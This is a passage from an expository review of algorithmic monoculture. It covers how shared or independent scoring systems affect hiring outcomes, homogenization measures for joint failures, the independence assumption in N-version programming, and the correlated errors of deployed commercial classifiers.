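The average hire is worth 0.667 under a common score, 0.730 with five independent firms and 0.749 with 25. The best possible average is 0.75, and hiring at random would give 0.5. Firms using the common score therefore lose about 11% of the value they could have had, far more than in the numerical examples for Kleinberg and Raghavan's two-firm theorem. Independent scores can lead to better hires even when they are much less accurate than the common one. If the noise in the 25 independent scores is doubled, the average hire is still worth 0.745. But Peng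 and Garg impose one system or the other on all firms, so their model doesn't show that firms would choose the common score if they had the choice.

Peng and Garg tested whether the result holds for trained models, whose errors are not fully independent, by simulating a labour market with census data from Texas. A "good" applicant was someone who earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained 45 simple models, each predicting this from a different pair of ten facts about a person, and kept the 20 most accurate. From these they drew 50 sets of five models with similar accuracy. For each set, they compared a market in which five firms each used a different model with the five markets in which all firms used the same one. In 47 of the 50 sets, the mixed market hired a larger share of good applicants than any of the five uniform markets.

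With Californian data, the mixed market beat all five uniform markets in only 19 of 50 sets, although it beat their average in 44. Beating all five is a demanding test, since firms could match the best uniform market only if they knew in advance which model was best. Peng and Garg also stress that the task is a toy, because predicting income differs from judging who would be good at a job. Still, the Californian result suggests that the advantage from a handful of overlapping models is much less dependable than the theorem implies. Peng and Garg suggest that the noise in this case may not be of the kind the theorem requires.

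### First choices and extra applications

Under a common score, an applicant who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets her first choice. Under polyculture, an applicant gets her first choice only if her score at that firm clears the cutoff, which is higher than under a common score.

Under a common score, an applicant with a true value of 0.6 has a 60% chance of getting her favourite job and a 40% chance of getting no job. With 25 independent firms, she is almost sure of a job but has only a 14% chance of getting her favourite, so her choice between the systems depends on how much risk she will accept. An applicant with a true value of 0.4 should prefer the common score, which gives him a 40% chance of a job, while the independent firms give him no chance. Earlier research on school admissions found a similar pattern. When schools break ties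 by lottery, more pupils get their first choice if each pupil has one lottery number for all schools than if each school holds its own draw.

These gains assume that applicants want different jobs. If everyone wants to work for the same firm, most will be disappointed under either system. Peng and Garg simulated a market with ten firms and varied how much applicants' preferences agreed. As agreement grew, applicants got jobs lower on their own lists, on average, but at every level of agreement they did better under the common score. Hedden and Raghavan add that a candidate with offers from every firm might be able to negotiate higher pay, but note that most research on competing offers is about people who already have a job.

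Applying to more firms raises an applicant's chance of a job only under polyculture, where each firm scores her independently. Under a common algorithm, every firm gives her the same score. Suppose that, in the market with 25 independent firms, everyone applies to every firm except one applicant with a true value of 0.6, who applies to only five. Her chance of a job is 53%, compared with 98% if she applied to all 25. Under a common score, it would be 60% whether she applied to one firm or five.

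Polyculture favours people with time and money, because they can send more applications. Peng and Garg cite 2021–22 figures from the Common Application, which many American colleges use, showing that applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Employers and colleges lose too, because a weaker candidate who applies everywhere can displace a stronger one who applies to a few. In the Texas experiment, letting applicants apply to different numbers of firms changed the accuracy of the mixed markets by 1.54% on average and that of the uniform markets by 0.056%. The near-perfect selection under polyculture therefore depends on applicants applying to similar numbers of firms, as well as on the noise.

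### When the highest score is a matter of luck

The condition on the noise matters because an applicant needs only one high score. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, compare this to judging two students by many noisy tests. Comparing the students' average marks shows who is better under almost any kind of noise. A market with independent scores in effect compares their best marks, which can be mostly luck.

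Take two applicants whose true values are one unit apart. The table shows how many times likelier the better one is to clear a firm's cutoff, depending on how far the cutoff lies above her true value:

| Kind of noise | Cutoff 2 units above | 4 units above | 10 units above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 17 | 110 | about 40,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Heavy-tailed, with a chance of 1/x² of exceeding x | 2.25 | 1.56 | 1.21 |

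As the number of firms grows, the cutoff rises. With Gaussian noise, a higher cutoff separates the two applicants more sharply. With heavy-tailed noise, it separates them less, because anyone who clears a very high cutoff has been so lucky that a one-unit difference in true value hardly matters.

Peng and Garg prove a theorem for each of the two extremes. Noise counts as light-tailed if the variance of the highest of n draws shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵝ for some positive β. In that case, as the number of colleges grows (the paper speaks of colleges and students), only the best students get a place. Noise counts as long-tailed if, for every d > 0,

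Pr[X > x + d | X > x] → 1 as x → ∞.

If an error that is already huge is almost certain to be larger still by any fixed amount, every student's chance of a place approaches the ratio of places to students, and selection becomes a lottery. Both theorems hold for any student preferences and for colleges of different sizes, as long as no college has a disproportionate share of the places. Exponential noise falls between the extremes. In simulations with 2,000 students and 1,000 places, adding colleges made little difference to who got in under exponential noise.

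Under long-tailed noise, the comparison with monoculture therefore reverses. A common score with the same noise distribution remains equally informative however many firms use it, while firms using independent scores end up selecting at random.

Only large errors in the applicant's favour cause this. If a recruiter occasionally rejects a brilliant applicant in a large market, another firm will hire her, but a recruiter who greatly overrates a weak applicant gives him a job. Real scores usually have a maximum, and bounded noise always counts as light-tailed, but the theorem may then require an unrealistic number of firms. Suppose each recruiter greatly overrates one applicant in a hundred, at random. With ten firms, about 10% of applicants are overrated by at least one recruiter, and they get offers ahead of better people. Only with several hundred firms is nearly everyone overrated by someone,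 so that the advantage cancels out. Neither paper measures the errors of real recruiters, so it is unknown which case is closer to an actual labour market.

### Combining the algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan accept that many independent algorithms can beat a single one of the same quality. They reply that the single algorithm could be better, because it could be an ensemble that combines the judgments of all the others. An ensemble could give each candidate the highest score she received from any of the separate algorithms. By Peng and Garg's theorem, it would hire only the best candidates as the number of algorithms grew.

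A combined algorithm can do better than polyculture by averaging each applicant's scores. Polyculture in effect decides by the highest score, while an average uses all of them. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, averaging is the best way to combine the scores. It divides the standard deviation of the noise by the square root of the number of scores, so 25 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 become one score with a standard deviation of 0.1. An average also remains informative under many kinds of heavy-tailed noise that make the highest score almost uninformative.

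Hedden and Raghavan checked this with simulations of 1,000 candidates, whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version, firms took turns hiring one person each. In the other, firms with ten jobs each hired simultaneously, and candidates had random preferences. Performance was the average value of the people hired, scaled from 0 for the worst possible group to 1 for the best. Over 1,000 runs, for every number of firms they tried, the ensemble performed best, polyculture was a close second, and an ordinary monoculture with one noisy score performed worst.

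Under the standard formulas for bell curves, performance on this scale is about (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between scores and true values. Hiring at random would therefore score 0.5, and a perfect result would score 1. With the numbers used here, an ordinary monoculture scores about 0.947. An ensemble of ten scores about 0.994, which closes most of the remaining gap.

The gain is smaller if the algorithms make similar mistakes. With an error correlation of 0.5 between every pair, even an ensemble of unlimited size would reach only about 0.971, because averaging doesn't remove errors that all the algorithms share. Shared errors would also weaken polyculture, so they aren't a reason to prefer it to an ensemble. But because of them, combining five models trained on the same data may achieve little.

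An ensemble also keeps the advantage of a common score for applicants. Since all firms use the same ranking, everyone who gets a job gets her first choice.

### Who would pool the information

The simulated ensemble receives every firm's information for free, which Hedden and Raghavan doubt is realistic. One firm might give candidates a personality test while another looks at their social media accounts. Each source may add only a little to the other, and collecting and cleaning the data from both costs money, so whoever builds the central algorithm may not bother. Pooling judgments is easiest when they already come from software, because a vendor can run several models on the same application and average the results. If they come from hiring managers, somebody has to ask every manager about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

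They again answer that competition will limit the damage, relying on the bound on welfare losses proved by Kleinberg and colleagues. But the firms in that model choose among existing rankings at no cost, so the bound doesn't show that any firm would pay to produce a new one.

Even if firms did pay for better tests, they would have little reason to contribute the results to an ensemble. A firm that knows something its rivals don't can hire people they undervalue, and it loses that advantage once the information goes into everyone's score. If 25 firms share an ensemble, a firm that pays for a better test bears the whole cost and gets about a twenty-fifth of the benefit. So the incentive that Hedden and Raghavan describe is a reason to expect firms to add private judgments, which would move the market back towards polyculture. An ensemble needs someone who gains from pooling, such as a vendor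 whose clients pay for accuracy, or a rule that makes firms contribute. Hedden and Raghavan say it is unclear whether ensembles are feasible in practice, and this incentive problem adds to the doubt.

### Giving up too early on a good option

The models so far take the available information as fixed, but decisions also produce information. An employer learns how good an applicant is only by hiring her. Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it leads to too little exploration, meaning too few trials of options whose quality is uncertain.

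Suppose restaurant A pleases 80% of its diners and restaurant B pleases 60%, but diners don't know this. Each has ten ratings. A has been unlucky and has five good ones, while B has six. New diners see all the ratings and choose the restaurant with the better average, so they go to B. Since nobody eats at A, its average stays at 50%. Diners will return to A only if B's average drops below 50%, and the chance that this ever happens is (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%. In the other 70% of cases, nobody tries A again, however many diners there are.

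Suppose the diners instead form five groups that start with the same twenty ratings but afterwards see only their own group's. Each group has a 70% chance of never returning to A, but the chance that all five stay away is only about 17%. If one group returns and stays with A, anyone who later looks at all the groups' ratings will have plenty of evidence about both restaurants and can see that A is better.

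Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version for two options that each either succeed or fail, with users who always pick the option that has the better record. Everyone starts with the same small sample of results. Under monoculture, all users see every later result, while under polyculture, users are split into k groups that each see only their own. Each group eventually settles on one option for good. Let w be the chance, given the starting sample, that a group settles on the worse option. A monoculture fails to identify the better option with probability w, while a polyculture fails only if every group settles on the worse one, which has probability wᵏ. If the groups settle on different options, evidence about both keeps accumulating and eventually shows which is better. If they all settle on the better option, its record approaches its true success rate and stays ahead. Since wᵏ is less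 than w unless w is 0 or 1, a monoculture is more likely to fail, provided there are enough rounds. In simulations with 1,000 choices, failures became rarer as the number of groups grew.

Failure here means that an observer who sees all the records still cannot tell which option is better. The theorem doesn't imply that users do better in separate groups, because each small group is as likely to settle on the worse option as one big group would be. In the long run, the average diner eats no better under polyculture. Diners gain only when someone collects the groups' records and tells everybody the result, much as an ensemble needs someone to combine its models' outputs.

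Hiring differs from choosing a restaurant because two firms can't hire the same person. Even firms that share a ranking have to move down the list and try people they are less sure about. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran a separate simulation 1,000 times, with 100 candidates, 200 rounds of hiring and various numbers of firms. Each candidate had a fixed chance of performing well in any round. Before the first round, firms saw five sample results for each candidate, the same five for every firm under monoculture and a different five for each firm under polyculture. In each round, firms took turns hiring the remaining candidate they rated highest. Every firm then learned how every hire had performed, although real employers probably wouldn't share this information with each other.

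Polyculture did better than ordinary monoculture for every number of firms. The firms hired better people over the 200 rounds, and an outside observer with all the records made fewer mistakes about which candidates were among the best. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that polyculture struck a better balance between trying uncertain candidates and relying on known ones. But some of polyculture's lead must come from starting with more information, which makes it hard to tell how much comes from the better balance. With ten firms, the polyculture starts with 50 sample results per candidate and the monoculture with five, and the outside observer sees all of them. The two-option theorem doesn't have this problem, because everyone starts with the same sample.

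Firms hired much better people with an ensemble that pooled all their starting samples than with ordinary monoculture or polyculture. The ensemble did about as well as polyculture on the observer's mistakes.

Hedden and Raghavan give several reasons why real platforms may avoid the problem. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn deliberately show some results that they don't expect to be the best, to learn about them. A shared algorithm can also explore by ranking options by an optimistic estimate of their quality, which gives a bonus to options with short records. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of hiring data from a Fortune 500 company in which such an algorithm selected a more diverse group of candidates than algorithms that ranked them by estimated quality alone. Even without deliberate exploration, a platform can learn enough if its users have different tastes, some ignore its recommendations,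 or a few like taking risks.

These reasons are stronger for search results than for hiring. A recruiter who looks at an unpromising profile loses a minute, while an employer that hires the wrong person may lose a year's salary, and much of what it learns will benefit other firms. The fixed number of jobs forces some exploration, but only as far down the list as there are jobs. If ten firms with one job each choose among 100 candidates, 90 go untried in every round, and under a common ranking a good candidate with a bad early record may stay among them for a long time.

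## Measuring whether failures fall on the same people, and testing what causes it

Models of hiring markets start from an assumption about how much firms' errors overlap. Researchers can measure the overlap in real systems by counting how often all the systems fail the same person.

Bommasani and colleagues compare this count with what unrelated failures would produce. Their homogenization score for k systems is

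H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (FAIL₁ × FAIL₂ × … × FAILₖ),

where FAILᵢ is the individual failure rate of system i. A score of 1 means that systemic failures are exactly as common as independence predicts. A score of 0 means that everyone gets at least one good outcome.

Suppose three firms each reject 20% of applicants. If their rejections were independent, all three would reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the applicants. If all three actually reject the same 5% of applicants, the score is 5/0.8, or 6.25. The highest possible score here is 25, which the firms would reach if they all rejected the same 20%.

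Researchers have to decide what counts as a failure. Where there is a right answer, a failure can be an error. In hiring, where people disagree about who deserved the job, it can be any rejection, but then a high homogenization score may only mean that the firms agree about who is qualified.

### How accuracy changes the score

Bommasani and colleagues divide by the expected rate because less accurate systems will fail more people jointly even if they have no particular tendency to fail the same ones. But the division doesn't remove the influence of accuracy. For two systems with the same failure rate p and error correlation r, the score is

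H = 1 + r(1 − p)/p.

With r fixed at 0.5, this gives:

| Failure rate of each system | Both fail | Score | Highest possible score | Chance that one fails if the other does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 5.5 | 10 | 55% |
| 2% | 1.02% | 25.5 | 50 | 51% |

When the failure rate falls from 20% to 2%, joint failures become about one-twelfth as common, but the score rises from 3 to 25.5. Someone who saw only the scores might think the more accurate pair was far worse for applicants.

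There is a case for a measure that behaves like this, because high overall accuracy makes it easy to overlook the people whom every system fails. Bommasani and colleagues wanted to draw attention to these people. They also found at most a weak relation between score and accuracy in their experiments with image and text models, though they acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed in general. Comparing two scores is still safe only if the underlying failure rates are similar.

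Bommasani and colleagues also discuss an alternative measure, which divides the joint failure rate by the failure rate of the best system. The result always lies between 0 and 1. The last column of the table is a special case of this measure. For the three firms it is 5/20, so if one firm rejects an applicant, there is a 25% chance that the other two do too. Bommasani and colleagues recommend the measure for cases where people can choose among systems, such as voice assistants, and need only one good option.

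### Scores for groups

The score requires a record of what every system did with each person. Privacy rules may prevent researchers from linking these records, and employers in different states may have no applicants in common. Bommasani and colleagues therefore define a second version, which needs only each system's failure rate for each group g:

H(group) = Σ W(g) × FAIL₁(g) × … × FAILₖ(g) / (FAIL₁ × … × FAILₖ).

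The weights W(g) add up to 1. They can be higher for larger groups, equal for all groups, or zero for every group except the one that fares worst.

Group scores stay close to 1 even when groups fare very differently. Suppose two tools both fail 30% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size. Each tool's overall failure rate is 20%, so the expected joint rate is 4%. The group calculation multiplies the two tools' failure rates within each group, which gives 9% and 1%, and averages the results to get 5%. The score is 5% divided by 4%, or only 1.25.

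A group score can also miss joint failures completely. For example, two tools might each fail one person in each of two groups of two people. The individual score is 2 if the tools fail the same people and 0 if they fail different people, but the group score is 1 in both cases.

### Models that learn from the same people

The component-sharing hypothesis predicts that the score will rise when systems share more of their parts. Bommasani and colleagues first tested this for training data. They needed records in which each person has several outcomes to predict, and they found three suitable sources:

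- US census data on 3.6 million people, from which they predicted whether someone had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance;
- the German Credit data set of 1,000 contracts, from which they predicted whether the credit risk was good or bad and whether the amount exceeded 2,000;
- records of 21,790 American law students, from which they predicted whether a student passed the bar exam and had above-average grades.

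They trained a separate model for each prediction. In one condition, all the models learned from data on the same n people, while in the other, each model learned from its own random sample of n people from the same source. They repeated this with four kinds of model (logistic regression, support vector machines, gradient-boosted trees and small neural networks) and averaged every result over 25 trials, with five training runs on each of five samples.

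Models trained on data from the same people generally had higher scores than models trained on separate samples, across all three sources and all four kinds of model. The two groups had almost identical error rates, so the comparison avoids the problem with accuracy described above, and checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

In some of the census results, though, the two conditions had similar scores, or the models with separate samples had higher ones. One reason is that systemic failures are rare, so a few people can change the score noticeably, especially in a test set as small as German Credit's, which has about 200 people. In the census data, the gap also narrowed as the samples grew, because two large random samples from one population are nearly the same. The experiment doesn't cover firms that collect data from different populations, whose models would differ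 much more than those in either condition.

The census experiment is also quite different from a market in which several firms judge the same application. A systemic failure in the experiment is a person for whom the models get all three predictions wrong: employment, income and insurance. Competing lenders would train their models to predict the same thing, usually whether a borrower repays. An error in a shared record could then mislead all of them in the same direction, so sharing data might matter more for lenders than it did in the experiment.

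Bommasani and colleagues also computed group scores for nine racial categories in the census data. These stayed near 1 and hardly changed with the amount of training data, while the individual scores were consistently higher. The gap is partly due to the way group scores are calculated, which keeps them low. But if failures were independent within each racial group, the individual and group scores would be about the same (exactly the same for groups of equal size). The gap therefore points to joint failures that race doesn't explain, which a fairness audit that only compares races would miss.

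### Models built on the same foundation model

A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. To test whether sharing a foundation model makes outcomes more homogeneous, Bommasani and colleagues compared adaptation methods that leave different amounts of the original model unchanged. Linear probing changes none of the model's parameters and trains only a simple classifier on top. BitFit changes only the bias terms, which are constants that the model adds at each step, and so keeps 99.92% of the parameters. Fine-tuning allows all of them to change. If sharing does homogenize outcomes, homogenization scores should be highest for probing, then BitFit, then fine-tuning, and lowest for models trained from scratch.

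For images, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and predicted whether each person wore earrings and whether they wore a necklace. They had also tried eyeglasses and neckties, but models made so few mistakes on these that nobody was misclassified on all four attributes. Some models were adapted from CLIP, a foundation model trained on a very large amount of images and text from the web. Others had the same architecture but were trained only on CelebA.

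The models trained from scratch had the highest scores, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Probing came next and fine-tuning last, so the prediction held among the models that used CLIP.

The text experiments used RoBERTa as the foundation model and four data sets: film reviews, news articles, material from Yahoo and posts from a forum with hate speech. The data sets have no people in common, so only group scores were possible. Texts were grouped by whether they used more male words, more female words or equal numbers of each. Probing again had the highest scores. BitFit and fine-tuning scored about the same, even though BitFit leaves nearly all the parameters unchanged and fine-tuning can change every one. The share of parameters two models have in common is therefore a poor measure of how much they share in practice. The text experiments included no models trained from scratch.

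Bommasani and colleagues conjecture that the models trained from scratch learned the quirks of CelebA, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others. This fits the data-sharing results, since the models trained from scratch all relied entirely on that one data set.

In the image experiment, the models that shared CLIP also benefited from far more data, so the result doesn't refute the hypothesis. Isolating the effect of sharing would require training a separate, equally good foundation model for each task, which would be very expensive. The result does suggest that a firm won't necessarily reduce joint failures by avoiding a popular foundation model if its only alternative is to train on a small public data set.

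### Cases that are hard for every system

Case difficulty, which makes failures overlap even without any sharing, can produce very high scores by itself. Suppose that any system fails 2% of the time on 90% of cases, and 82% of the time on the other 10%. Each system's overall failure rate is then 10%. Two systems with no shared component, whose errors are independent on any given case, both fail

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.76%

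of cases, instead of the 1% that one gets by multiplying the overall rates. The score is 6.76 out of a possible 10, and the error correlation is 0.64.

In general, if θ is the chance that a system fails a particular case, and p is the average of θ over all cases, then

chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if all cases are equally hard, so a high score for deployed systems, whether hiring tools or language models, doesn't show that they share anything. The data-sharing experiment avoids this problem by comparing two conditions on the same cases. Difficulty affects both scores, so the difference between them can show the effect of sharing.

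In the 1980s, engineers trying to make software safe enough for aircraft and railways used N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting each other and a majority vote decides between the outputs. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and they disconnected if their outputs differed. Swedish railways used a similar method for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the outputs differed. The expected gains in reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

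Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the assumption that programs fail independently is almost never right. They define θ as the proportion of all programmers whose program would fail on a given input, and prove that randomly chosen programs fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input.

When some inputs are harder than others, a vote among programs can be much less reliable than it would be if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real programs, so they illustrated this with made-up distributions. In one example, a single program fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs, and on almost 99% of inputs no programmer's version fails. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. With the uneven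 difficulty, it cuts the rate by a factor of about 100, and getting below one failure in a billion inputs takes 17 programs instead of five.

They also found that adding programs can make a vote less reliable if there are inputs on which more than half of all programmers go wrong. The same is true of an ensemble that decides by majority. In the example with 2% and 82%, three systems voting together fail in about 9.3% of cases, hardly better than the 10% for a single system. As more systems join, the rate rises back towards 10%, because the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on the hard cases.

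### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They weren't allowed to discuss the task with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not weed out the same faults from all of them.

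Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the results with those of a program that earlier researchers had tested extensively. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs.

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, ten times the roughly 126 expected if each program had failed independently at its own rate. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one would be expected under independence. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

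About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but on a computer with limited precision, comparing cosines gives wrong answers in borderline cases. Several other programmers, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

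Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from one application and from short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. They also say it shows that calculations based on independence overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

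The overlap may have occurred because some parts of the problem were harder for everyone. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had caused them trouble. Another possible explanation is that testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, debugging makes each program more reliable but makes the remaining failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in a mathematical model.

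It is also hard to separate difficulty from a common cause. Eckhardt and Lee's θ depends on which programmers one considers. If they are all like these students, the mistake about cosines counts as difficulty, but one could also blame a gap in what computer science courses taught. Similarly, a résumé may be hard to judge because it contains too little information, or because every current screening tool was trained on data with few résumés like it. If researchers estimate difficulty from the failures of existing tools and subtract it, they will also subtract part of the effect of shared data, and so underestimate that effect.

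### When developers differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to programs drawn from a single population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens when teams deliberately use different methods, so that each team may find different inputs hard. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the chances that systems built by two methods fail a given case, and p₁ and p₂ are their averages, then

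chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so two systems built by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose there are equal numbers of two kinds of case. One method fails on 18% of the first kind and 2% of the second, and the other method does the reverse, so each fails on 10% overall. Two systems built by the same method both fail on 1.64% of cases. Two systems built by different methods both fail on only 0.36%, which is less than the 1% that independence would give. Littlewood makes the same point about systems in general in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

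It is hard to find methods with opposite weaknesses and to prove that they have them. For systems in which two out of three programs must be right, every simple rule Littlewood and Miller found for choosing methods depended on conditions nobody can check in practice. Testing may not settle the matter either, because programs that rarely fail almost never fail together. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

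The other obstacle to N-version programming used to be cost, since writing N programs costs about N times as much as writing one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with the method again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But if one language model writes all the versions, they will presumably have more in common than the 27 students' programs did.

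### Training several models on one data set

Competing firms may all have to learn from the same data set. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer can use it to train k accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. They aim to make joint failures nearly as rare as they would be if each model had its own data set. The paper contains theorems but no experiments.

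The simplest method is to divide the data. If three lenders share 30,000 records, each can train its model on a different 10,000. If q is the chance that a model trained on 10,000 records gets a particular applicant wrong, all three models get her wrong with probability q³. But each lender learns from a third of the data, so q may be higher than it would be with all 30,000 records.

Cohen and colleagues also study what happens if every model uses all the data. Many training methods involve random choices, such as a model's starting values, and a number called a seed determines these choices. Training again with a new seed may correct an error caused by the seed, but it won't correct one caused by the data.

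They use a property called pointwise replicability to guarantee that errors come mostly from the seed. A method has this property to degree ρ if, for any given case, two models trained with the same seed on different random samples give different answers with probability at most ρ. The property makes models more alike only when they share a seed. If changing the data rarely changes the answer, most of the remaining variation has to come from the seed, and each firm can use its own.

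The proof imagines a table for a single applicant, with a row for every seed and a column for every possible training sample. Each cell records whether the resulting model gets her right. Replicability means that nearly all the cells in a typical row agree. If the average error q is below one half, at most a proportion 2q of the rows can be mostly wrong. For a typical training sample, a new seed therefore leads to an error only if it belongs to one of these bad rows or if the sample happens to be an exception in its row. This gives the main theorem. For at least a proportion 1 − √ρ of training samples,

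chance that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

Suppose q is 5% and ρ is 0.0001. Then for at least 99% of training samples, the probability that three models trained with different seeds all fail the applicant is at most 0.11³, or about 0.13%. The theorem gives no guarantee for the remaining 1% of samples. Three copies of one model would all fail her 5% of the time, compared with 0.0125% for three models trained on separate data sets.

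Replicability takes a lot of data, and the amount grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/ρ², so a value of ρ ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many records. Three separate samples require only three times as many records as one. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the data into separate samples unless a developer needs replicability for some other reason. Their main theorem is more useful for explaining when new seeds help than for training models.

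No method can make up for information missing from the data. Suppose that one suitable applicant in 1,000 has a kind of career that a model can recognise as suitable only if it has seen an example. If the models all train on the same sample of 1,000 people, there is about a 37% chance that it contains no such example, and then every model may reject these applicants, however many models there are. With 5,000 people, that chance falls to about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of joint failure on a given case below γ requires a sample larger by a factor proportional to log(1/γ).

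Dividing the data doesn't remove differences in difficulty between cases either. The joint failure rate of two models trained on separate halves is the average of q² over all cases, which is Eckhardt and Lee's formula again. Cohen and colleagues show that joint failures become rare as the data grow if some rule classifies every case correctly and the models choose from a class that includes that rule. If no available rule is perfect, the models may keep failing on the same cases, and the joint rate can be anywhere between the square of the individual failure rate and the individual failure rate.

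A shared foundation model adds another common cause. Suppose that, for some type of applicant, training a foundation model goes well half the time and badly half the time. Tools built on a good foundation model never fail these applicants, and tools built on a bad one fail 20% of them. If two firms use separately trained foundation models, they both fail such an applicant 1% of the time, on average. If they share one, they both fail the applicant 2% of the time, because a bad foundation model affects both firms at once. The firms generally can't fix this by repeating only the fine-tuning. This example compares shared and separate foundation models of the same average quality, which the CLIP experiment did not do.

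## How often deployed systems and language models fail on the same cases

Commercial AI systems fail on the same cases far more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured this for nine systems that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ offered between 2020 and 2022. Three classify text as positive or negative, three label the emotion on a photographed face, and three recognise spoken words. Toups and colleagues used an earlier audit's record of the systems' answers on eleven public data sets to count the cases that all three systems for a task got wrong.

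The table gives six of the eleven results, with the joint failure rates expected under independence and the homogenization scores.

| Data set | Best system fails | All three fail, expected | All three fail, observed | Score | Chance that both others fail if the best one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (EXPW) | 27.2% | 3.6% | 18.1% | 5 | 67% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 | 59% |
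| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 | 32% |
| Chinese food-delivery reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 | 53% |
| Spoken digits (AMNIST) | 1.5% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 | 13% |

Joint failures were more common than expected on all eleven data sets. The two very large scores come from very accurate systems, for which the score exaggerates the overlap. The last column is easier to compare across rows, and it lies between 42% and 67% for nine of the eleven data sets. So when the best system fails someone, there is roughly an even chance that both of the others would have failed them too.

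Later versions of the systems did little to reduce the failures they shared. Toups and colleagues looked at every instance in which a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. Both competitors had also made 27% of the errors that such a system could have corrected, but these shared errors accounted for only 10% of the improvement. For example, the error rate of Amazon's system on the food-delivery reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. The system correctly judged 78 reviews that all three systems had previously misjudged, but it began to misjudge 78 others that both competitors already had wrong, so the number of joint failures stayed the same.

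This pattern could arise even if the systems shared no components, because some cases are harder than others. A case that both competitors get right is probably easier, so an update to the system that fails on it is more likely to correct the error. Still, people whom every system fails benefit less from improvements than the accuracy figures suggest.

### Hard cases, and a comparison with doctors

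Toups and colleagues could not test whether the systems shared data or components, because the companies disclose so little about them. They did check whether the systems tended to fail together on difficult pictures. In one of the face data sets, ten people had labelled each picture, and the systems failed together more often on pictures that the labellers disagreed about. But joint failures exceeded the expected rate at every level of disagreement, even when all ten labellers agreed, so ambiguity to humans is at most part of the explanation.

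They also fitted a model in which some cases are hard for every system and errors are otherwise independent. The best fit usually made 20% to 30% of cases hard, with failure rates on those cases two to five times the average, which they call "quite extreme". Even a good fit would not be strong evidence that difficulty explains the shared failures, because the model's two adjustable parameters let it match many patterns whatever their cause. Three systems can produce zero, one, two or three failures on a case, and once the average failure rate is fixed, only two of those four proportions can vary freely.

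The comparison with doctors used 656 photographs of skin lesions, with biopsies to establish which were malignant. Two prominent models failed together more often than expected, and two board-certified dermatologists did so even more, so replacing doctors with software would not necessarily make failures overlap more.

The models' overlap depended on skin tone. Both models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected for the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often than expected for the lightest. The dermatologists' overlap was about the same for all skin tones, but higher than the models' in each group.

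On the 356 images that both dermatologists judged correctly, the models' errors looked independent. On the 155 that both got wrong, the models failed together more often than expected. For two systems with given failure rates, extra joint failures always come with equally many extra joint successes, so the models also succeeded together more often than expected on these images, which puzzled Toups and colleagues. Images that are hard for doctors therefore seem to be hard for both models too, although the judgments of two doctors are a weak measure of difficulty.

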